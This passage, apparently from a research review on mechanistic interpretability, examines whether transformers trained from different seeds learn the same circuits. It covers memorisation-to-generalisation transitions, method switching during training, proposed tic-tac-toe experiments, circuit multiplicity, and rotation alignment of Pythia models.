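The upper threshold is less certain. Gibson and colleagues estimated it at about 7,000 chains, based on the time between a model's first use of pairs and the first clear sign of memorising. That time grows roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so it would be about 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that models had memorised, is nearer 5,000.

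### A method that appears and then fades

In the middle range of chains, a model loses a method that works on new data. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a similar loss in two-layer transformers without MLPs. The models learned to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and an unlabelled third character from the same class as one of the other two.

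Every class kept the same label throughout training, so there were two ways to answer. A model could match the third character to the similar one in the prompt and copy its label, as an induction head does. Or it could learn the usual label of each class and look for that label in the prompt. To tell these apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. After the swap, a model that copies gives the swapped label, while a model that relies on memory gives the usual one.

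The models mostly copied at first. Copying and memory were both present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and after that the models relied on memory. The second attention layer hardly changed during this period. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position instead.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different points in the same run. When they gave earlier versions of the model the final second layer, the change from copying to memory still occurred at the same point in training. When they froze the first layer, the model kept the method it had at that point. In the Markov-chain models, by contrast, the first layer kept the same function and the second layer changed. So a model can change its method by replacing only part of a circuit, and the part it replaces depends on the task.

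The two methods compete for the first layer, but each contributes to the second layer, which they share. This helps to explain why copying appeared at all. On data that only copying could solve, training stalled for a long time. Models given the second layer from a finished run learned to copy quickly, even though that run had ended by relying on memory.

The direction of the change depended on the training data. The matching character in the prompt was normally a different drawing from the one the model had to label, which probably made copying slightly less reliable than memory. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing twice, copying persisted. They also saw no decline in copying in a 12-layer model, but large models lose copying much more slowly, so a longer run might have shown one.

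A similar rise and fall occurs in modular arithmetic. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on rules of the form $z = ax + by \pmod{29}$, where the model had to infer $a$ and $b$ from examples in the prompt. Six-layer models trained on 256 of the 841 possible rules became better at rules they had not seen, then worse. Models with two or four layers did not show this reversal. The six-layer models probably had enough capacity to memorise the training rules after learning a more general method.

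### When should the change happen?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, give a formula for the timing. They compared transformers with two ideal predictors: one that knows the exact set of training tasks, and one that knows only the wider distribution from which those tasks came. The first has a lower training loss but is more complex. After $N$ training steps, the balance between them is

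$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorising method's advantage in loss, $\Delta C$ is a measure of its extra complexity, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. This $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss falls and has nothing to do with attention. The model behaves mostly like the general predictor while $\eta$ is negative and mostly like the memorising one when it is positive. The change comes at $\eta = 0$:

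$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving the loss advantage would make the change take four times as long. If the two methods made almost identical predictions, $\Delta L$ would be close to zero and the change might never happen in practice.

With three fitted constants, including one inside $\Delta C$, the formula closely predicted the outputs of transformers on three kinds of task, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for linear regression. The measure of complexity is rough, because Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it from how far standard software could compress the code and data for each predictor. The formula also does not include the seed, so it describes when a typical run changes but not why two runs with the same settings differ.

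It also suggests a different view of very diverse data from Gibson and colleagues'. In the formula, a model always memorises eventually if doing so lowers the loss even slightly. Gibson and colleagues think the model lacks the capacity to memorise above their upper threshold. Both accounts predict no change in a run of ordinary length, so the disagreement is hard to settle by training a little longer.

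### How a memorised solution can block a general one

A method that a model learns early can also slow the learning of its replacement. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, propose that how fast one circuit learns depends on how much of the loss another has already removed. Musat and colleagues prove a version of this for induction heads.

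In their pair-completion task, let $f_r$ be the probability that the last token of the prompt is rare, which here means that the model can't memorise its partner. Let $f_v$ be the probability that a common token appears with a partner other than its usual one. Memory alone gives the right answer in a share $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ of prompts. The loss on those prompts is already close to zero, so they no longer help to train the induction head. Its gradient falls to a fraction

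$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

of what it would be without the memorised solution. If 10% of the final tokens are rare and 20% of the common ones have an unusual partner, the fraction is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. The induction head would initially grow about 3.6 times more slowly. If both probabilities were zero, it would receive no gradient and would have no reason to form.

The result relies on the assumptions behind the map of competing induction heads, and it is exact only in the limit of very confident memorised answers and a very large vocabulary. Prompt structure also matters, since the gradient roughly doubles if the relevant pair appears twice in a prompt made up mostly of other pairs.

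The theorem can hold even though memory helped copying to emerge in the handwriting models, because the circuits differ. In Musat and colleagues' model, the memory circuit runs straight from the current token to the output and shares no attention layer with the induction head. In the handwriting models, memory and copying both use the second layer, so progress on one can help the other.

### Partial rules in Nim

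Models can also use a partly correct rule for part of training. In the simplest version of the game Nim, two players take turns removing one, two or three objects from a pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four. From a pile of 7, a player should take 3, the remainder when 7 is divided by 4.

A coarser rule might use only whether the pile is odd or even. For a pile of 7, it would rule out taking 2 but would not distinguish between taking 1 and taking 3, so a model that guessed between them would be right half the time.

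In *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, Villani, Daniels and colleagues (2026) observed language models pausing at partial rules of this kind while learning Nim. These rules correspond to cosets, the same kind of grouping by remainder described earlier for clock-face addition. The researchers could install a particular partial rule, or help the model avoid it, by changing the curriculum (the sequence of training tasks).

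If every run pauses at the same partial rule, runs that learn at different speeds will seem to have different solutions until the slowest moves past it. But a partial rule can also become a lasting part of a model's solution. In the experiments on tracking rearranged objects, models that first learned to predict parity went on to use it in their final method.

### How sorting heads divide their work

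Sorting models change too, but mostly in which numbers each head copies. Urdshals and Urdshals followed one of their two-head models through training. It learned to sort within about a hundred steps. The two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers for some time after that, before each came to copy its own ranges.

The local learning coefficient fell as the heads specialised. This coefficient estimates how narrow the region of low loss is around a model's weights. When it is low, many nearby settings of the weights work about as well, which the underlying theory treats as a sign of a simpler solution. The heads also specialised without weight decay, although less cleanly.

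The division of labour between heads may have made the model simpler, but it probably accounts for only part of the fall in the coefficient, because the coefficient also fell slightly in a model with only one head.

When the numbers in the lists were closer together, this split was temporary. One head's ranges shrank until it switched to lowering the scores of the numbers that the other head copied, a role called copy suppression. Removing this head at the end of training didn't reduce accuracy but raised the loss slightly, so even a small reduction in loss can sustain a late change in a head's role.

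The change went in only one direction. A model whose heads had split the numbers into ranges changed to copy suppression when it trained further on closely spaced lists, but a model that had reached copy suppression did not change back when it trained on the original lists. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest two reasons. Copy suppression has a much lower coefficient, so it may be harder to leave through training. Also, a head can lose its ranges gradually, but there seems to be no equally gradual way back.

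All these models still find the next number by attending to slightly larger ones, so they arguably stay in one solution family throughout training. However, their heads form quite different circuits at different steps.

### Why some runs stay where they are

The single-stage and two-stage sorting models provide the clearest evidence against late switching. Gatmiry and colleagues classified 775 trained models of different widths after 60,000 steps and again after 100,000. None had moved from one group to the other. Sixteen had stopped sorting altogether, 14 of them at the smallest width.

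None of the other 759 runs changed, so the chance of a run changing during those 40,000 steps is probably below 0.4%. At that rate, fewer than 1% of runs would have changed in the first 60,000 steps, far too few to explain the widths at which the two groups were almost equal in size. The rate could have been higher earlier in training, and the learning rate was falling towards the end, which makes late changes less likely. The comparison is still strong evidence that the two groups aren't simply runs going through the same solutions at different speeds, but it doesn't rule out a change early in training.

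A late change is most likely when training can reach another method that would lower the loss or work as well with smaller weights. Memorising lowers the loss for a transformer trained on 1,000 Markov chains, and a wave-based circuit reduces the weight penalty for a clock-face adder. Switching would help the sorting models much less, because both of their methods reach a loss near zero. Their gradients are also small. When a model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the gradient on that token's logit has size $1-p$, which at $p = 0.9999$ is one ten-thousandth of the largest possible value. The optimiser partly compensates by rescaling small gradients, so weak gradients alone may not stop a model from switching methods.

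Single-stage models also get almost no training signal to correct their failures on consecutive numbers, because the expected number of fully consecutive lists over a whole run is about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. Their second attention layer has little useful behavior for training to strengthen, since it almost never attends to the number that the model predicts next. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that training may never have pushed the layer to become useful.

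Two-stage models face a different obstacle. They might be able to sort with smaller weights if they stopped using the second layer, but the first layer would have to take over gradually while the second was still working. Such a path may exist, but training does little to push a model along it once the model sorts almost perfectly.

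## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Longer training did not move any sorting model from one group to the other, which is evidence against training time as the explanation in that case. Experiments could also test the predictions of the other explanations, which include symmetry, starting weights and chance during training (any random influence after the first step, mainly the order of the data).

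| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | The outcomes are equally common, and alignment makes them identical | Some outcomes are more common, or a difference remains after alignment |
| Starting weights | A run keeps its solution family when the data order changes, and the shares of the families shift with the initialisation scale | Runs from the same starting weights disagree as often as runs from different ones |
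| Training time | Runs change family if training continues, and eventually agree | The families persist however long training lasts |
| Chance during training | The same starting weights lead to different families under different data orders | Every data order leads to the same family |

Tic-tac-toe would be a good task for testing these predictions because its rules are simple and the models take little compute to train. Researchers could train two-layer transformers on random games. After each move, a model would predict either a legal next move or a marker that ends the game, so it would have to recognise a completed line.

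It could do this in at least two ways. In the gathering method, the first attention layer collects all the squares held by the player who just moved, and an MLP compares them with the eight possible lines. In the threat method, the model computes after each move which squares would win for that player. On the player's next turn, the second attention layer retrieves this list from two moves back, and an MLP checks whether the new move is on it. Nobody appears to have looked for these methods in trained models, so the example is hypothetical.

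### How to classify a trained model

Only the threat method needs the second attention layer, so an ablation can tell the two methods apart. The researchers would run the model on games that a player has just won, replacing the second layer's attention output with its output from a game still in progress. Only a gathering model should still predict the end marker. They could classify a model as gathering if it still predicts the marker for at least 95% of wins, as using threats if it does so for at most 5%, and as mixed otherwise.

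Researchers should choose the test, the replacement values and the thresholds before seeing any results, so that they can't pick whichever method gives the answer they prefer. Yavuz found that zeroing neurons and replacing their values with those from other questions led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also running an analysis on networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The current tic-tac-toe test would fail this check, because an untrained network recognises no wins and the test would classify it as a threat model. The researchers therefore also need to check that a model recognises wins before the replacement. Running the test on two hand-built models, one for each method, would show whether it can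 detect a real difference.

Unfamiliar inputs provide a separate check. In the game 1, 5, 2, 9, 3, the first player completes the top row. Suppose the list wrongly continues with 4 and 8. A gathering model should still find the completed row and end the game. A threat model checks only whether the newest move completes a line, and 8 does not, so it should continue the game. Neither model was trained on such lists, so the result would support the ablation but couldn't replace it.

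The ablation needs no alignment, because it uses each model's own activations. To compare two models within a family, researchers would have to match the models' attention heads, fit a rotation between their residual streams and try all eight versions of the board. They should fit the alignment on some games and test it on others, with mismatched games as a baseline. A stricter test would transplant one model's aligned activations into the other and check whether the second model still plays correctly.

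### One model, many circuits

A researcher who instead searches each model for a circuit may find differences that come from the search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this problem in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, but it contained 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly.

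When the researchers treated the neurons as logic gates, they also found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" both describe XOR, but they use different intermediate steps. The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. This median fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least for up to four functions.

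The paper notes that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control a model, but uniqueness does matter when comparing models trained from different seeds.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2, an early language model. The task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. After finding one circuit, they searched for a second, penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each produced the right name every time when run alone.

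However, this doesn't show that the intact model uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the connections of one circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance, although more than 90% of the other circuit remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when everything around it is switched off.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that such differences often mean little. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a task that involved copying repeated sequences, varying the frequency of the words. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

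Their method can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to test whether two circuits are equivalent in each case, by running each circuit on the inputs that produced the other.

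*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes much of this ambiguity to overdetermination, where several pathways can each produce the same behaviour alone. It recommends more targeted interventions. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the researchers could change one stored threat and check whether the model ends the game on the wrong square.

### What attention maps can hide

Inspecting one component at a time is riskier still. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that match brackets. The string [()] is valid, but ([)] isn't. A programmer would keep a stack of the brackets still open and check each closing bracket against the most recent one. An attention head that did this would attend mainly to the last unmatched bracket.

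A transformer can also solve the task by making matched brackets cancel. Suppose the second layer gives an opening bracket and its partner attention weights $w_o$ and $w_c$, and they contribute vectors $v_o$ and $v_c$. A matched pair should not affect later predictions, so

$$w_o v_o + w_c v_c = 0, \qquad \frac{w_o}{w_c} = e^{s_o - s_c}$$

where $s_o$ and $s_c$ are the attention scores. The vectors are fixed, so the difference $s_o - s_c$ must stay the same whichever closing bracket comes last. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that it is necessary for perfect predictions at every length, and sufficient in a suitable construction, if the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket.

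Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that attends equally to every token. With uniform attention, the contributions of ( and ) in the string [() cancel, which leaves [, so the next closing bracket must be ]. The attention map would show no sign of the method.

Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer models from 40 sets of starting weights. The models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training, but most didn't have stack-like attention. The average squared difference between two models' attention maps was about 2.2, not far below the 2.85 for random maps. When the researchers fixed the first layer to an ideal form, the average difference fell to 0.24.

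The models' attention maps do vary, which is a reason to run a causal test. The variation alone doesn't establish that the models used different methods, because very different maps can produce the same cancellation. The models also didn't fully learn the cancellation, since they did much worse on strings about 16 times longer. Wen and colleagues say that their results don't rule out interpretable attention patterns or contradict work that analyses whole circuits.

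### Crossing starting weights with data orders

Once the classification is fixed, the researchers could take ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders and train a model on every combination. If the starting-weights explanation is right, all ten models with the same starting weights will fall into the same family. If only the data order matters, all ten models with the same data order will.

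The two influences can also combine. In the simplest case, weights $i$ contribute a push $a_i$, data order $j$ contributes a push $b_j$, and the model learns the gathering method when

$$a_i + b_j > 0$$

Starting weights that strongly favour one family would then lead to that family under every data order, and only borderline weights would lead to different families under different orders. An order that favours gathering for one set of starting weights would also favour it for all the others, so the data orders would have a consistent ranking.

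A different pattern would show a stronger interaction:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | Gathering | Threats |
| Weights 2 | Threats | Gathering |

Every row and column is evenly split, so neither factor predicts the result alone, but together they determine it. Adding a row effect and a column effect cannot produce this table, because the two gathering cells require $a_1 + b_1 + a_2 + b_2$ to be positive, while the two threat cells require the same sum to be zero or negative.

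Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, ran a full grid of this kind. Their six-layer transformers learned from statements about the distances, angles and other relations between cities, without seeing the coordinates. Yang and Park then trained each model on a new type of question about pairs of cities and tested it on combinations of regions missing from this second stage. Across 278 seeds, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the losses after the first stage were within 5% of one another.

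One experiment paired the starting weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine and trained all 90 new combinations. A seed's original score barely correlated with how well its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best seed's starting weights averaged only 15% with other data orders. The best new combination scored 36%, higher than either of the seeds it came from.

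Yang and Park interpret this as evidence of an interaction, but caution that each combination had only one run. The same correlations would appear if the scores depended mostly on rounding errors or other uncontrolled noise. Repeating each combination with identical settings would distinguish these explanations, because a true interaction would give the same result again. With only ten seeds, the 95% intervals for the correlations run from roughly −0.7 to 0.6, so the starting weights could still have a moderate effect of their own. The study also measured test scores rather than which solution family each model learned.

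Other, smaller experiments have varied both starting weights and data order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) did so when adapting language models to new tasks and found that the two factors contributed about equally to the spread in scores. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders on long addition. Neither paper classified its models by their circuits. The sorting study did, but it varied only the starting weights.

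### Copying a run partway through

A crossed grid can show that data order matters, but not when. For that, the researchers could save a tic-tac-toe model at steps 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, make 20 copies at each point, and continue each copy with different random games. If a share $p$ of the copies from one point learn the gathering method, two of those copies agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

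Even if the saved weights had no influence, two runs would agree 62% of the time, given the overall split of 26% to 74%. If the starting weights decide the family, nearly all copies made at step 0 should agree. If chance during training decides it, agreement averaged over many runs should start near 62% for copies made at step 0 and rise at the point where the choice becomes fixed.

The copies should differ only in their data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this. The method restores the optimiser's record of past gradients along with the weights, and doesn't repeat the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training. It also reorders the remaining data in blocks, so that both copies have been trained on the same text whenever they are compared.

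Kwok and colleagues describe earlier experiments that trained copies of image networks on different batch orders. Copies made after an early unstable period ended in the same region of low loss. Kwok and colleagues' own test changes the weights once, so it measures how sensitive a run is at one moment, whereas fresh data disturb the run at every later step. Neither set of experiments classified the final networks by method, so the branching test still has to be run on an algorithmic task with known families.

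### Rotating the starting weights and the data

Symmetry makes an exact prediction about individual runs. The researchers would first train a tic-tac-toe model from starting weights $\theta_0$ on a fixed list of games $D$. They would then apply a quarter turn of the board, $g$, to both the weights and the games, and train again. If $F^T$ again stands for $T$ training steps, then

$$F^T(g\theta_0,\, gD) = g\,F^T(\theta_0,\, D)$$

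The second model should be a rotated copy of the first.

This result follows from the mathematics, so a failure would usually mean that the code, the optimiser or some hidden randomness breaks the symmetry. Rounding errors can also grow during training. The researchers should therefore train the unrotated model twice and measure how far the two runs drift apart.

Rotating only the starting weights is more informative:

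$$F^T(g\theta_0,\, D) = g\,F^T(\theta_0,\, g^{-1}D)$$

Training from the rotated start on the original games is equivalent to training from the original start on games rotated the other way. Rotating the board can't turn a gathering model into a threat model. So if the starting weights alone decide the family, the rotated start should produce the same family as the original start, and a different family would mean that the particular games mattered.

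Symmetry also predicts which flaws should be equally common over many runs. The top row, bottom row, left column and right column are rotations of one another, so each should be equally likely to be the line a model recognises least reliably. Symmetry doesn't predict how a diagonal compares with an outer row, because no rotation or reflection turns one into the other.

They could then remove part of the symmetry by making games that open in the left column twice as common. Flipping the board top to bottom would still leave the data unchanged, but swapping left and right would not. The top and bottom rows should therefore remain equally likely to be the weakest line, but the left and right columns may no longer be. If the balance between gathering and threats also changed, that would mean the data affect the choice of family too, which symmetry cannot explain.

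No one appears to have published a paired experiment of this kind on a game-playing transformer. Silverstein and colleagues removed a symmetry of the attention heads, but that symmetry belongs to the architecture, not the task.

### Training longer and predicting the outcome

To test whether training time explains the difference, researchers would continue every run to ten times its original length and classify its circuit at regular intervals. Suppose runs switch from gathering to threats at a constant rate, and half have switched by step 10,000. By step 100,000, only about one in a thousand ($0.5^{10}$) would still use gathering. The researchers should track each run individually, because the overall shares would stay the same if equal numbers switched in each direction. The learning rate must also stay high enough for runs to switch.

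Gatmiry and colleagues came closest to running this test with their sorting models, but they extended training by only two thirds. They leave open whether researchers can reliably predict the final method early in training.

In tic-tac-toe, researchers could try to predict which circuit family a run will learn from measurements such as the relative size of the two attention layers. These measurements should not depend on the order of the heads or the orientation of the board, or the predictor would have to learn each symmetric copy separately. The researchers should test the predictor on runs they didn't use to build it. Always guessing the larger family would be right 74% of the time, so 80% accuracy would be only a small improvement. If the predictor works at step 0, that would support the starting-weights explanation. If it works only from step 1,000, the early data probably matter too,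 and copies of a run made before that step should often end up in different families.

Yang and Park found that some outcomes are set well before training ends. They took checkpoints from 266 of their runs, all at the same loss, and trained them on the new questions. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the fully trained models. The loss itself predicted the scores poorly, since only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 best.

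An intervention should follow, because prediction doesn't establish a cause. Yang and Park trained two poor models to match the internal representation of a good one, and their scores on the new questions rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left their scores near chance. The corresponding experiment in tic-tac-toe would change the quantity that predicts the family, for example by enlarging the second layer's starting weights. It would then check whether the share of models in each family changes as it did in sorting.

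### How many runs are enough?

If a share $p$ of runs end in some family, the chance that $n$ independent runs miss it completely is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The table gives this probability for a family as common as the two-stage sorting models, and for two rarer ones.

| Share of runs | Missed by 7 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 12% | 5% | 10 |
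| 5% | 70% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 93% | 90% | 299 |

Detecting a change in how often a family appears takes more runs than finding the family. An experiment would need about 60 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 26% to 50%, and about 330 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 26% to 36%. Zhao and colleagues used 80 runs for each mixture of training data in their language-model experiments, which is enough to detect a large shift but probably not a small one.

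A ten-by-ten grid has 100 runs but only ten sets of starting weights. If the weights alone decide the family, the grid gives only ten independent outcomes, and there is a 5% chance that none belongs to the family found in 26% of runs. Training 50 sets of starting weights on two data orders each would better test whether changing the data order changes the family. About 19 of the 50 pairs should end up in different families if the weights have no influence ($50 \times 2 \times 0.26 \times 0.74$), and none should if the weights alone decide the family.

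If the causal test mislabels 2% of models, a family that seems to make up 1% of runs could consist entirely of mislabeled models, however many models the researchers train. To check, they would have to examine each of those models with a different intervention from the one used to classify them.

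## Do language models trained from different seeds contain the same circuits?

No exact rule determines the next word of ordinary text, so researchers can't write down every possible method for a language model and test for each one. Instead, they compare what they can measure in any model, mainly attention patterns, activations and predictions. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of small language models, because van der Wal and colleagues trained it from nine more seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

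### Attention heads in retrained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They used 50 seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five for each with twelve. To compare two heads, they gave both models the same prompt, wrote each head's attention weights as one long list and took the cosine similarity of the lists. The stability of head $h$ in model $m$ is

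$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{k}\ \overline{\cos}\left(A_h^m,\, A_k^n\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of models, the bar is an average over prompts, and $k$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$. Because the score uses the best match, the order of the heads doesn't affect it.

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. The dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, so the dip is not mainly due to similar heads forming in different layers.

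A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline. GPT-style models attend only to the current token and earlier ones, so every head gives the first token's full attention to itself. Compare a head that attends only to the previous token with one that spreads its attention evenly. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n}{n}}$$

This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and part of that fall may be due to this arithmetic.

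Heads in the middle layers were also the least like the other heads in their own layer. A head with many near-duplicates is easier to match in another model, so redundancy may partly explain the high scores in early and late layers.

Replacing Adam with AdamW, a version with weight decay, clearly raised stability in the eight- and twelve-layer models and barely changed how well they predicted text. Layers with larger query weights had been less stable, which fits the idea that growing weights make heads differ more between seeds.

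The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it with a different score that ignores rotations, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. When they ablated individual heads, they found that in later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions, but the correlations were small and noisy.

### When and where a head appears

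Previous-token heads, the first half of an induction circuit, are simple enough to look for in every seed. Trott measured the average weight that each head gives to the preceding token,

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

and followed the highest value in each model through training. These curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly, so the dates are better evidence of consistency. The rise began between about steps 512 and 2,000, slightly earlier in larger models.

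Even among the smallest models, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only attention, so these heads may not all contribute to predictions in the same way.

Different training runs also share a temporary failure. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a stage in training when models choose the wrong one of two names, apparently because it occurs twice in the prompt. At the low point, nine Pythia-160M runs averaged 27.7% accuracy, well below chance. Replacing the second occurrence with a different name shifted all nine towards the right answer.

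Three of those nine runs were supposed to vary only the starting weights. Tang and colleagues checked the released files and found that these runs had the original model's weights again by step 1, so the runs can't isolate the effect of initialisation. Three of the other runs do start from different weights, but their data order differs too.

Even repeating a seed doesn't reproduce a model exactly. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights and data order, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. They tested how well a preference for an animal passed between the two models through training on number sequences. The preference passed only about as well as it did between models with the same starting weights but different data orders. Some of the differences between seeds may therefore be no larger than those between repeats of one seed.

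The heads that do a job can also change while the method stays the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In several sizes of Pythia model, heads that copy the correct name, Mary, appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens. Individual heads later gained or lost this role, but the method persisted and was similar across sizes. The study used one run per size, so it can't separate the effect of the seed from that of size. Its results do suggest comparing what heads do before comparing where they are.

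### Are the models rotated copies?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) claims that separately trained transformers differ mainly by a rotation of their residual streams. McCann tests this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations. Its encoder estimates how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each scaled by that estimate.

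McCann ran nine Pythia-70m models, trained from different seeds, on the same text. McCann then subtracted the averages and fitted the rotation $R$ that best maps one model's activations onto another's. The same kind of fit matched the two boards in MetaOthello.

An autoencoder trained on the first model reconstructed the second model's unrotated activations poorly. From the third layer on, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. After rotation, its reconstructions captured 85% to 99% of the variation.

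The rotations themselves looked random. For a rotation in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

and the trace of a large random rotation is close to zero. With $d = 512$, the expected distance from no rotation at all is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, and the measured average was 31.99. Independent random starting weights make such a result likely because of the rotation symmetry described earlier. But a fit between two models with no features in common would probably look just as random, so this number doesn't show that the features match.

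A common similarity score doesn't detect the change of coordinates. To compute it, researchers train one autoencoder on each model and match each decoder direction to the closest one in the other autoencoder by cosine similarity. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match above 0.5, and the average was 0.91 to 0.93. The score leaves out the encoder, so it doesn't test whether one model's dictionary works on the other's activations.

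Those high scores are puzzling. If a random rotation separates the models, their dictionaries should be rotated too, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically be only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them. Comparing the autoencoders' directions before and after training would test this.

Good reconstruction is also weaker evidence of shared circuits than it seems, because a rotation could pass the test by matching only the overall spread of the activations. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained on brackets, random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98.

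A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer. Rotation clearly recovers some of the match between the models, but even a correlation of 0.44 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

McCann also built steering vectors, directions that push a model towards a certain kind of output, and added them to models trained from other seeds without rotating them. The vectors often had much larger effects on those models than on the original. This is evidence against using raw coordinates across models, but it doesn't test whether rotating the vectors fixes the problem.

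Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotated vectors on larger language models from different families. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated vectors steered the model 92% as strongly as vectors from the best unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. This is stronger evidence than reconstruction because the words were new and the vectors changed the model's output.

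A rotation can even align the representations of models trained on different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matched English and French representations correctly 98% of the time at the best layer. The remaining mismatch was spread over many dimensions, and a more flexible map didn't improve the matching.

### What a rotation would not detect

Two models whose activations align reach similar intermediate results, but they may compute those results differently. Aligning activations with a rotation, or comparing algorithmic cores, could therefore match a Clock adder with a Pizza adder even though they add in different ways.

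McCann's bracket models give some evidence of a difference that the rotation doesn't capture. Four models shared fixed input and output weights with a fifth, and McCann aligned their heads, neurons and residual streams with it. If their circuits matched, the effect of ablating a component in one model should have predicted the effect of ablating its counterpart in another. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69. Each covers ten components, so a value of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Still, all four were well below the 0.99 that McCann had set in advance as the standard.

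Yang and Park found signs of a deeper difference between Pythia seeds. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked them questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten Pythia-160M seeds. They then trained the weakest seed to match a strong seed's activations at layer 10 of 12, before and during fine-tuning.

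Training the weaker model to copy the strong seed's activations at one layer raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%. Training it to preserve its own activations at that layer gave only 26%, and copying the strong seed's activations at layer 2 gave no extra benefit. If the two seeds had differed only by a rotation, copying should have helped little, because the weaker model would already have had the same information in other coordinates. Adam-type optimisers complicate this argument slightly because they don't treat all coordinates alike.

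### Do their predictions converge?

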